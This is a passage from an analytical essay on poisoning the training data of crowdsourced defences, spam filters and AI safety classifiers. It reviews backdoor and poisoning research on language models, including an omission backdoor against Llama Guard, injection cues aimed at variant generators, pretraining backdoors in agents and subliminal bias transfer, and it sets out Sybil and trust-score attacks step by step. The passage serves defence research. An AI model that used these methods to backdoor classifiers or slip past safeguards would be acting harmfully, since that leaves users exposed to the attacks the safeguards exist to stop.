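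Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the web text used in the first stage of training, then turned each model into an agent with three more stages of clean training. The backdoor had to survive those stages and make the agent run an attacker's command. They counted a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

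With 250 documents, no attack succeeded at any model size tested. With 2,500, the success rate was at most 1.4 per cent. With 50,000, it was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and other runs in the study varied a lot, so this uneven pattern may be due to chance. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the same 100 billion tokens, the stronger attack's success rate rose from 13 per cent in the smallest model to 93 per cent in the largest.

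The figure of 250 therefore applies only to a simple behaviour measured before any further training, and the number needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. Pallakonda and colleagues also support the broader finding that more clean data gives little protection against a backdoor.

General damage seems to follow a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share grew. The damage followed a power law, growing in proportion to the share raised to some power. In a simple smooth model of learning, that power would be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured power was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. They did not hold the number of poisoned examples fixed while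 adding clean data, so their results do not rule out that the number matters too.

### Small classifiers that retrain often

Most automated defenders are much smaller than a chatbot and are retrained far more often, so results from pretraining may not apply to them. The fine-tuning experiments are a closer match. Llama Guard 4, the safeguard that Huang and colleagues poisoned, is itself a language model with 12 billion parameters, and its developers update it by fine-tuning. A spam filter that scores individual words has much less in common with these models.

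The type of attack probably matters more than the size of the classifier. A backdoor relies on a trigger that almost never occurs in honest data, so adding clean examples does not contradict it. But when a campaign tries to get legal questions blocked, every harmless legal question in the training set is evidence against the false rule. An attacker therefore probably needs a nearly constant number of false reports if the targeted feature is rare, and a certain share of the examples with that feature if it is common. The attack on TikTok, in which five variants of one app were enough, fits the prediction for rare features. But neither that experiment nor the one by Huang and colleagues kept the amount of poison fixed while greatly increasing the honest data, so this remains a prediction.

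The number of false reports an attacker needs each month also depends on how the defender retrains. Suppose five corrupted examples are accepted each month. If the defender keeps all its old data and retrains from scratch every time, the training set will contain 60 corrupted examples after a year, even if no single month looked suspicious. If the attack depends on the number of corrupted examples rather than their share of the data, limiting the attacker's share of each month's reports would not stop the total from growing.

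If the defender instead continues training last month's classifier on new reports alone, old poison may fade. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples removed almost all of the effect of poison placed at the start. However, an update of a few hundred examples gives old poison much less time to fade, and five new corrupted examples make up a much larger share of the update. The classifier may also forget real attacks.

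### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence with a mathematical guarantee about how many false reports an attack needs. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and lets the classifiers vote on every new item. A hash function, which computes a number from an example's content alone, assigns each example to a part, so adding one example never moves the others. If training always gives the same result on the same data, one added example can change only one classifier, and therefore only one vote.

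Suppose 101 classifiers classify a legal question, and 70 label it harmless and 31 malicious. If an attacker changes 19 of the harmless votes, the question still passes, 51 to 50, but changing 20 blocks it. With two possible verdicts and an odd number of classifiers, a majority of a votes to b holds for up to (a − b − 1)/2 changed votes. Replacing an honest example counts as a deletion and an addition, which can affect two different parts and so change two votes. The 70 to 31 result therefore withstands only nine replacements.

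This guarantee holds for each item separately, so it can protect a small group in a way that a limit on average error cannot. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors if the trigger works only because of poisoned training data. But unusual items often have closer votes, because each classifier has seen few similar examples. A legal question that passes by 55 votes to 46 is still guaranteed to pass after four changes, but not five.

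Each classifier also has to learn from a small part of the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training examples. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to classify, they could guarantee it against nine.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a reason for this difference. If a learner needs n clean examples to judge an item correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. A learner needs few examples to recognise digits, so the defender can split the data into more parts. The conjecture also implies that more honest data can help even when the number of poisoned examples matters, provided the defender uses it to train more classifiers rather than larger ones. *Improved Certified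 Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by assigning each example to several classifiers in a planned way.

Generating variants before the split can break this guarantee. The 18 poisoned reports in the chatbot experiment produced about 60 corrupted examples. If the defender hashes each example separately, they could reach up to 60 of the 101 classifiers, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. A single report with 1,000 variants would almost certainly reach every classifier.

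The defender can avoid this by assigning each report to a part before generating its variants, and keeping the variants in that part. The 18 reports then affect at most 18 classifiers, and the 70 to 31 result still holds. This works only if the generator processes each part separately, since a prompt that combined reports from several parts would let one report influence all of those parts. Any later step that all the classifiers share, such as adjusting a common threshold, must also not depend on the reports.

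The same limit applies to genuine reports. If a new jailbreak gets past all 101 classifiers, each genuine report can change only one vote, so the vote can't block the jailbreak until at least 51 reports arrive. Rapid Response, by contrast, learned to block a whole type of jailbreak from a single example. An operator could add a temporary rule outside the vote to block the new jailbreak immediately, but the guarantee would not cover that rule's mistakes.

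## Checking reports, reporters and rules

Dividing the training data among many classifiers limits the damage from false reports that the defender has already accepted. The defender can also check reports before learning from them, give more weight to people who have reported accurately before, and test new rules before they block anyone. Each of these checks stops some attacks but also takes time, reduces coverage or rejects honest reports.

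### What reproducing an attack proves

To reproduce a reported attack, an operator runs the file on an isolated machine, visits the web page or types the prompt into the chatbot. If no harm follows, the operator can set the report aside. This removes many false labels, as well as invented accounts that name something testable, but it can also remove genuine reports. If a jailbreak works only one time in five, an operator who tries it once will reject the report 80 per cent of the time. The operator needs 14 tries to bring that below 5 per cent.

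Successfully reproducing an attack proves that the reported item does harm, but not that all of its features are related to the harm. The page about the unpaid parcel fee steals card numbers, whatever layout the fraudster copied. Crafted attacks therefore pass this check, as the poisoned jailbreaks did in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

The operator could also remove parts of the item and repeat the test. If the page still collects card numbers without the copied layout, the layout should not influence the rule. Deleting each sentence of a 40-sentence jailbreak in turn takes 40 trials, which a computer can run in minutes. But an attacker could make the misleading feature necessary for the attack to work. A jailbreak disguised as a contract dispute may stop working without the contract, so the test would not exclude its legal wording from the rule.

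Human inspection is a weak substitute. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators examined images from 16 kinds of poisoning attack. They missed more than 86 per cent of the poisoned images that had slight alterations and correct labels. People may spot an odd paragraph more easily than a slight change to a picture, but they would still have to know that the paragraph mattered.

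If a language model processes the report, the operator also has to keep the reported text separate from the model's instructions. This is hard in variant generation because the attacker knows roughly what the model's task will be. Huang and colleagues point out that any request for variations contains cues that an attacker can exploit and the developer cannot easily remove. A developer could screen reports, use an injection-resistant generator, or pass on only a description of the jailbreak, chosen from a fixed list of strategies. The last option would keep the attacker's words from reaching the generator, but it would also leave out the details of any strategy not on the list.

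Tracing a report's origin helps an operator assess claims that nobody can reproduce, such as a break-in at another company. The operator asks who first saw the attack and what records they have, then counts all copies of one observation as a single source. AuthRank's scores instead measure how other documents build on a report. Tracing would not have exposed the false complaints about Tor relays, because they came from honest companies. Victims may also be unwilling to share their records.

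### Giving more weight to reliable reporters

In *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems* (ACM Queue, 2005), Vipul Ved Prakash and Adam O'Donnell, who built spam filters at Cloudmark, described a system based on reporters' track records. A user who receives spam sends the system several fingerprints, which are short numbers computed from the message. Similar messages should produce the same fingerprints, so one report can cover many slightly different copies. A fingerprint enters the shared catalogue of spam only after several trusted users have supported it. If it matches both spam and wanted mail, the system stops using it to block messages.

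In *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash* (Haskins, 2005), Prakash explained how people who report spam become trusted. The system began with a few trusted reporters, including Prakash, some early users and Cloudmark staff. Newcomers gained points by agreeing with them, and anyone who disagreed with the consensus could lose points. A spammer therefore had to report other spam correctly before he could overturn a verdict. Prakash argued that the system became harder to cheat as it grew, because the spammer had to outweigh more trusted people. But he gave no measurements of attempted attacks, and Cloudmark kept many of the details secret.

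*Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) gives formulas for a similar method. Each reporter has a trust score T between 0 and 1. A correct report raises it to T + α(1 − T), at most once per period, and each wrong "not spam" report lowers it to T − βT. Here α sets how quickly reporters gain trust and β how quickly they lose it.

With α at 0.1, a newcomer rewarded every day has a score of 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n days. If the system trusts reporters with scores above 0.9, the newcomer becomes trusted after 22 days. With β at 0.9, a single penalty then cuts the score from 0.90 to 0.09, and the reporter needs another 21 rewarded days to regain trust.

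Imagine that 10,000 people have reached this level and that the system blocks a message when the combined trust of those reporting it exceeds 0.2 per cent of that number, or 20. (Zheleva and colleagues used the same percentage in their main experiments.) An attacker opens 23 accounts and correctly reports real spam from each for 22 days. On the twenty-third day, they all report a competitor's newsletter. Their combined trust is 20.7, so the system starts sending it to everyone's spam folder.

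The attacker loses nothing by this, because the formulas penalise only false "not spam" reports. The accounts may even gain trust, since the system rewards some of the first people to report a message that it later classifies as spam. Honest readers who move the newsletter out of their spam folders lose 90 per cent of their trust each time. Zheleva and colleagues recognised that the system could penalise honest users this way and suggested allowing it to do so only for a limited time after a verdict. They expected little danger to private mail, because an attacker would have to report a nearly identical message. For newsletters, they suggested that users put the ones they want on a personal list of approved mail.

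An operator could instead have staff review a sample of newly blocked newsletters and take trust away from those who reported them falsely. In the example, the attacker's 22 days of work would then be good for only one attack, which would still succeed until the review.

Zheleva and colleagues also simulated attackers who mixed false reports with correct ones. Attackers held 15 per cent of 1,000 accounts and made half of each day's reports, and 30 per cent of the attackers' reports were correct. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, no attackers remained in the trusted group, but the group also excluded 22 per cent of the honest users. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the group included every honest user, and attackers made up 14 per cent of it. Strict penalties did not keep out patient attackers who always reported correctly, but their share of the trusted group stayed below 20 per cent, close to their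 share of all accounts.

Requiring trusted users to agree also reduces how much spam the system catches. If one report were enough to block a campaign, 34,803 trusted users at a large email provider would have covered 43.8 per cent of the labelled spam campaigns that had got past the existing filter. Coverage fell considerably when the researchers required more than one report. They could not measure how much legitimate mail the system would have blocked, because the data did not reliably identify which mail was legitimate.

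### One attacker posing as many reporters

The 23 accounts in the example are a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, proved four results about systems that have no central authority to check identities. They show why simple substitutes for such an authority fail:

- If newcomers must solve a costly computing puzzle, an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 people.
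- If newcomers can solve their puzzles at different times, even one slow computer can create any number of identities, one after another.
- If five existing members can vouch for a newcomer, five dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like.
- If honest members do not coordinate when they check newcomers, an attacker can show a different identity to each group. With 1,000 honest members and 50 vouchers required, this yields 20 identities.

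Douceur concluded that a large system cannot realistically meet the conditions for preventing the attack without a central authority. A spam filter or bug bounty programme has an operator who can fill this role, for example by asking for a phone number, a payment or proof of identity. These checks make the attack more expensive but not impossible. At £1 for each phone number, the 23 accounts would cost £23. Making accounts wait to earn trust does not limit the size of the attack, because 2,300 accounts can earn it in the same 22 days as 23.

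Identity checks also discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who reports a break-in that the company wants to hide. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification by a trusted authority or stated the problem without solving it.

### Testing what a new rule would block

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which tests how each new training message affects a filter's accuracy. They drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from existing mail, trained one filter with the new message and one without it, and compared the two filters' mistakes, repeating this five times. Each dictionary attack message made the filter misclassify an average of at least 6.8 more of the roughly 25 legitimate test messages. The worst of 120 ordinary spam messages caused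 4.4 more mistakes.

A threshold between those figures separated the two groups, but most of the attack messages were very long. Shorter attack messages would probably each do less damage and could fall below the threshold. The test did not detect the focused attack at all.

The test also depends on trusted data. Han and colleagues cite evidence that poisoning less than 1 per cent of a trusted set defeated five defences that compare training examples with it. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of these defences perform worse than random selection. Operators therefore should not refill the trusted set automatically with mail or prompts from outsiders.

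Testing by subgroup can reveal a narrow attack if the operator has thought of the right group. If a new rule raises the false positive rate from 1 to 20 per cent for a group that makes up 1 per cent of harmless traffic, the overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.19 per cent. Detecting that change against a known baseline nine times out of ten, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, takes about 25,000 randomly chosen harmless items.

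If the operator examines the group separately, 20 items from it are enough. An alarm that sounds when the rule flags two or more of them will detect the rise 93 per cent of the time and sound falsely 1.7 per cent of the time. A random sample needs about 2,000 harmless items to include 20 from the group on average, and about 2,800 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least 20. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1 to 5 per cent, nine times out of ten takes about 130 items from the group, or 13,000 harmless items chosen at random.

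The attack that made a chatbot's safeguard flag 98 per cent of legal questions would have shown up in a test with only two or three such questions. But an attacker can also target a product name, a file format or a combination of the two, and no operator can list every possibility. Testing 500 groups with 20 items each takes 10,000 items and should produce about eight false alarms per update. Recorded traffic also cannot include what people will start to send next week, as the allergy attacks showed.

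### Limiting how far and how long a bad rule acts

An operator can make up for some of these gaps by first running a new rule without blocking. The rule records what it would have blocked in current traffic while the old rules stay in force. The filter in the first section's example checked 9,900 harmless domains a day, so a group that makes up 1 per cent of them would supply 20 items in about five hours. During that time, real attacks that only the new rule can catch would get through, and the trial would not reveal a backdoor unless somebody used its trigger.

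A staged release immediately protects some users from a poisoned rule, but it also gives the operator a weaker warning. Suppose that a filter has a million users, that one in 1,000 of them visits a certain shop each hour, and that a poisoned rule blocks the shop. If the operator gives the rule to 1 per cent of users for the first four hours, it blocks 40 visits instead of 4,000. If one blocked visitor in 20 complains, the operator receives two complaints instead of 200 and may dismiss them. If the report was true, the other 99 per cent of users also have no protection from the attack during those four hours.

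An expiry date limits the damage from a false rule when nobody complains. The operator sets the rule to lapse after, say, a day unless new evidence supports it. The rule's own matches, such as automatic sightings of a wrongly listed shop, should not count as new evidence. Attackers can exploit expiry by filing another false report each day to keep a harmless site blocked, or by not using a phishing page until the rule against it lapses.

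Wrongly blocked people also need a way to appeal, and someone outside the operator's company may be the first to notice the mistake. The parcel fraudster can appeal too, so the operator must re-examine the site before removing the block. Appeals work poorly for people who do not know that a filter has hidden their messages. Appeals also do not help with missed attacks, because an attacker who benefits from a gap will not report it.

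Rollback is harder for a classifier than for a list, because there is no single entry to delete. If the operator discovers the poisoning after 30 daily updates, restoring the last clean version also discards what the classifier learned from genuine reports in that time. The operator can avoid this by recording which report produced each training example, then removing the bad report and all its variants and retraining on the rest. Since Anthropic could build a classifier in under an hour, retraining may be quick compared with working out which reports were bad.

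### Filtering and rewriting the training data

Some recent defences try to clean the training data automatically. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts with a small set of examples that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. A model trained on separate images converts every training image into a list of numbers. SAGE uses these lists to compare each image with the confirmed examples, giving more weight to the most similar. If those are mostly poisoned, it removes the image.

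The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10. In attacks without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2 per cent of the 50,000 training images. The attacks then succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time. These results are strong, but they come from images and depend on having some confirmed poison for comparison. Filtering attack reports would be harder because the filter would have to separate poisoned attacks from ordinary ones that also look dangerous.

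*TraceGuard* (2026), which presents another filtering method, warns that such filters can remove legitimate examples from some sources more often than others. If the reports from one country's banks look unusual, for instance, a filter may discard them and leave those banks with less protection. The paper also warns against treating a removal as proof that the contributor meant harm, so an operator should not automatically lower a reporter's trust score when a filter removes their report.

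Rewriting keeps every example but changes its wording. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite each training example before fine-tuning, using similar harmless examples as a guide. They tested this defence against five backdoor attacks on four chat models. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded, averaged over all 20 combinations, and the running time each defence added in one combination.

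| Defence | When it acts | Attack success (%) | Added time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6 | – |
| Rewriting guided by harmless examples | Before training | 30.7 | 38 |
| Rewriting without examples | Before training | 40.2 | 14 |
| CROW | During training | 68.6 | 96 |
| CleanGen | While the model answers | 49.0 | 619 |

Guided rewriting gave the best protection on average, though almost a third of the attacks still worked. Halloran and Bhatt did not test it on a safeguard classifier, where it would be risky because their rewriter tries to turn harmful text into harmless text. If a developer rewrote a real jailbreak and kept its "unsafe" label, the result would be a harmless message labelled as an attack, which is what a poisoner wants to add.

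Poisoned training data can also remain effective after it is rewritten. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked a model to answer ordinary questions briefly while favouring a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that visibly favoured the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models came to favour it too. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably prevented this, including having another model paraphrase every answer and using a filter that had a full description of the attack.

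Every training example in these tests was poisoned unless the researchers said otherwise, so they had far more control over the data than someone who files reports would have. The attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, and both are 40% poisoned, so adding clean data from other sources should weaken the attack. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on where data came from with audits of the whole dataset and of the trained model. Their own audits of trained models detected the attack only some of the time.

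### Is there time to check?

Operators who act on unverified reports usually reason that attacks spread quickly, checking is slow, and delay does more harm than error. If all three claims are true, it is better to block first and correct mistakes later.

The premise about speed is well supported, since phishing campaigns and new jailbreaks can do their damage within hours, and the British cyber security centre has observed that attackers have become faster since September 2026. But a fast response matters most against attacks that hit many people with the same page or file. A slow break-in at one company leaves more time to examine the evidence.

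The claim that checking is slow is an old one. Prakash and O'Donnell wrote in *Zero-Hour, Real-Time Computer Virus Defense through Collaborative Filtering* that antivirus staff took up to 24 hours to analyse a virus and release a defence. They were promoting Cloudmark's faster system, but some checks take even longer, such as working through a long threat report or waiting for a second blocklist.

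Other checks take little time. A computer can visit a page or try a prompt in seconds, and a classifier can process 10,000 test items in minutes. Reporters build up their records before they send an urgent report, so looking up a trust score causes no delay. In Anthropic's test, evaluating a new classifier took much less time than deploying one can take, so skipping the evaluation would have saved little of the total time. The premise therefore justifies postponing the slow checks but not skipping the fast ones.

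Whether waiting does more harm than blocking by mistake depends on the target and on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose that 90 per cent of unverified reports are true, that a real phishing page catches ten victims an hour, and that a full check takes two hours. Waiting for the check would then add an average of 18 victims per report. If each false report blocks a shop with 200 visitors an hour, and correcting the mistake takes a day, blocking at once would prevent an average of 480 legitimate visits per report, or about 27 for each victim saved. Many people would accept that, since a stolen card number does more harm than a failed visit.

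A temporary rule offers a much better trade-off. If the block lasts only for the two hours of the check, it saves the same 18 victims and loses 40 visits, or about two for each victim. The operator can act quickly without leaving an unverified rule in place.

However, averages are a poor guide when an attacker chooses the target. A report against a well-known site with 20,000 visitors an hour is much less likely to be true. If the chance is 10 per cent, a two-hour block saves two victims and blocks 36,000 legitimate visits on average, so the operator should check the report before blocking anything. An attacker could also time a false report for a small shop's busiest two hours, so the operator should limit how often it blocks the same site without proof.

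A temporary rule should be narrow, covering one page or close copies of one prompt, because nobody has yet checked what a broader rule would block. It can therefore stop copies of an attack while someone checks the report, but the classifier has to catch new variants. The need to respond quickly supports blocking on an unverified report for a short time, but it gives little reason to train a classifier on that report before checking it.

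### Can a defence be fast, general and robust?

Huang and colleagues end *Rapid Poison* with the stronger claim that rapid response systems "cannot simultaneously achieve" fast adaptation to new threats, generalisation good enough to keep the system useful, and robustness to manipulated training data. If this were always true, better checks could improve one of these only by weakening another.

The paper introduces the claim with the words "This suggests" and does not prove it. A proof would need definitions of how fast, general or robust a system would have to be, and the paper does not give them. The support comes from experiments in which a fast system that generalised well was easy to poison.

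Their backdoor, the Omission Attack, is the best evidence that generalisation can help an attacker. The attacker chooses a theme, such as a well-known fictional world, and finds harmless messages that mention it. He removes the theme and gets the edited messages into the training data labelled "unsafe". The classifier then seems to learn that the theme signals safety. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, it missed 87 per cent of general harmful requests with the theme added, compared with 6 per cent after clean training.

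At most three training conversations mentioned the theme, so the classifier probably relied on what it had learned before fine-tuning. It also reacted to the theme's meaning, missing 15 per cent of jailbreaks when the researchers only inserted characters' names but 55 per cent when they worked the theme into the text. A less capable classifier might have learned a narrower association and left a smaller gap in the defence.

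Other results in the paper weaken the claim. The backdoor also worked when the researchers skipped variant generation and put the altered messages directly into the training data, so giving up that step would not make a classifier safe. The injection-resistant generator stopped the attack on legal questions, although Huang and colleagues did not measure whether it made the system slower or worse at recognising new jailbreaks. This shows that robustness to one attack can improve without any demonstrated loss of the other two properties, but it does not prove that all three are compatible.

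If one genuine report can make a defender block a whole class of messages, and the defender cannot tell genuine reports from false ones, then one false report can make it block a harmless class. Voting among separately trained classifiers avoids this only by weakening the effect of genuine reports too.

The condition about telling reports apart allows for checks. For instance, a developer who examines the generated examples might be able to respond quickly to a genuine report and hold back a poisoned one. The added robustness would depend on how often the check fails against an attacker who knows about it, which Huang and colleagues did not measure.
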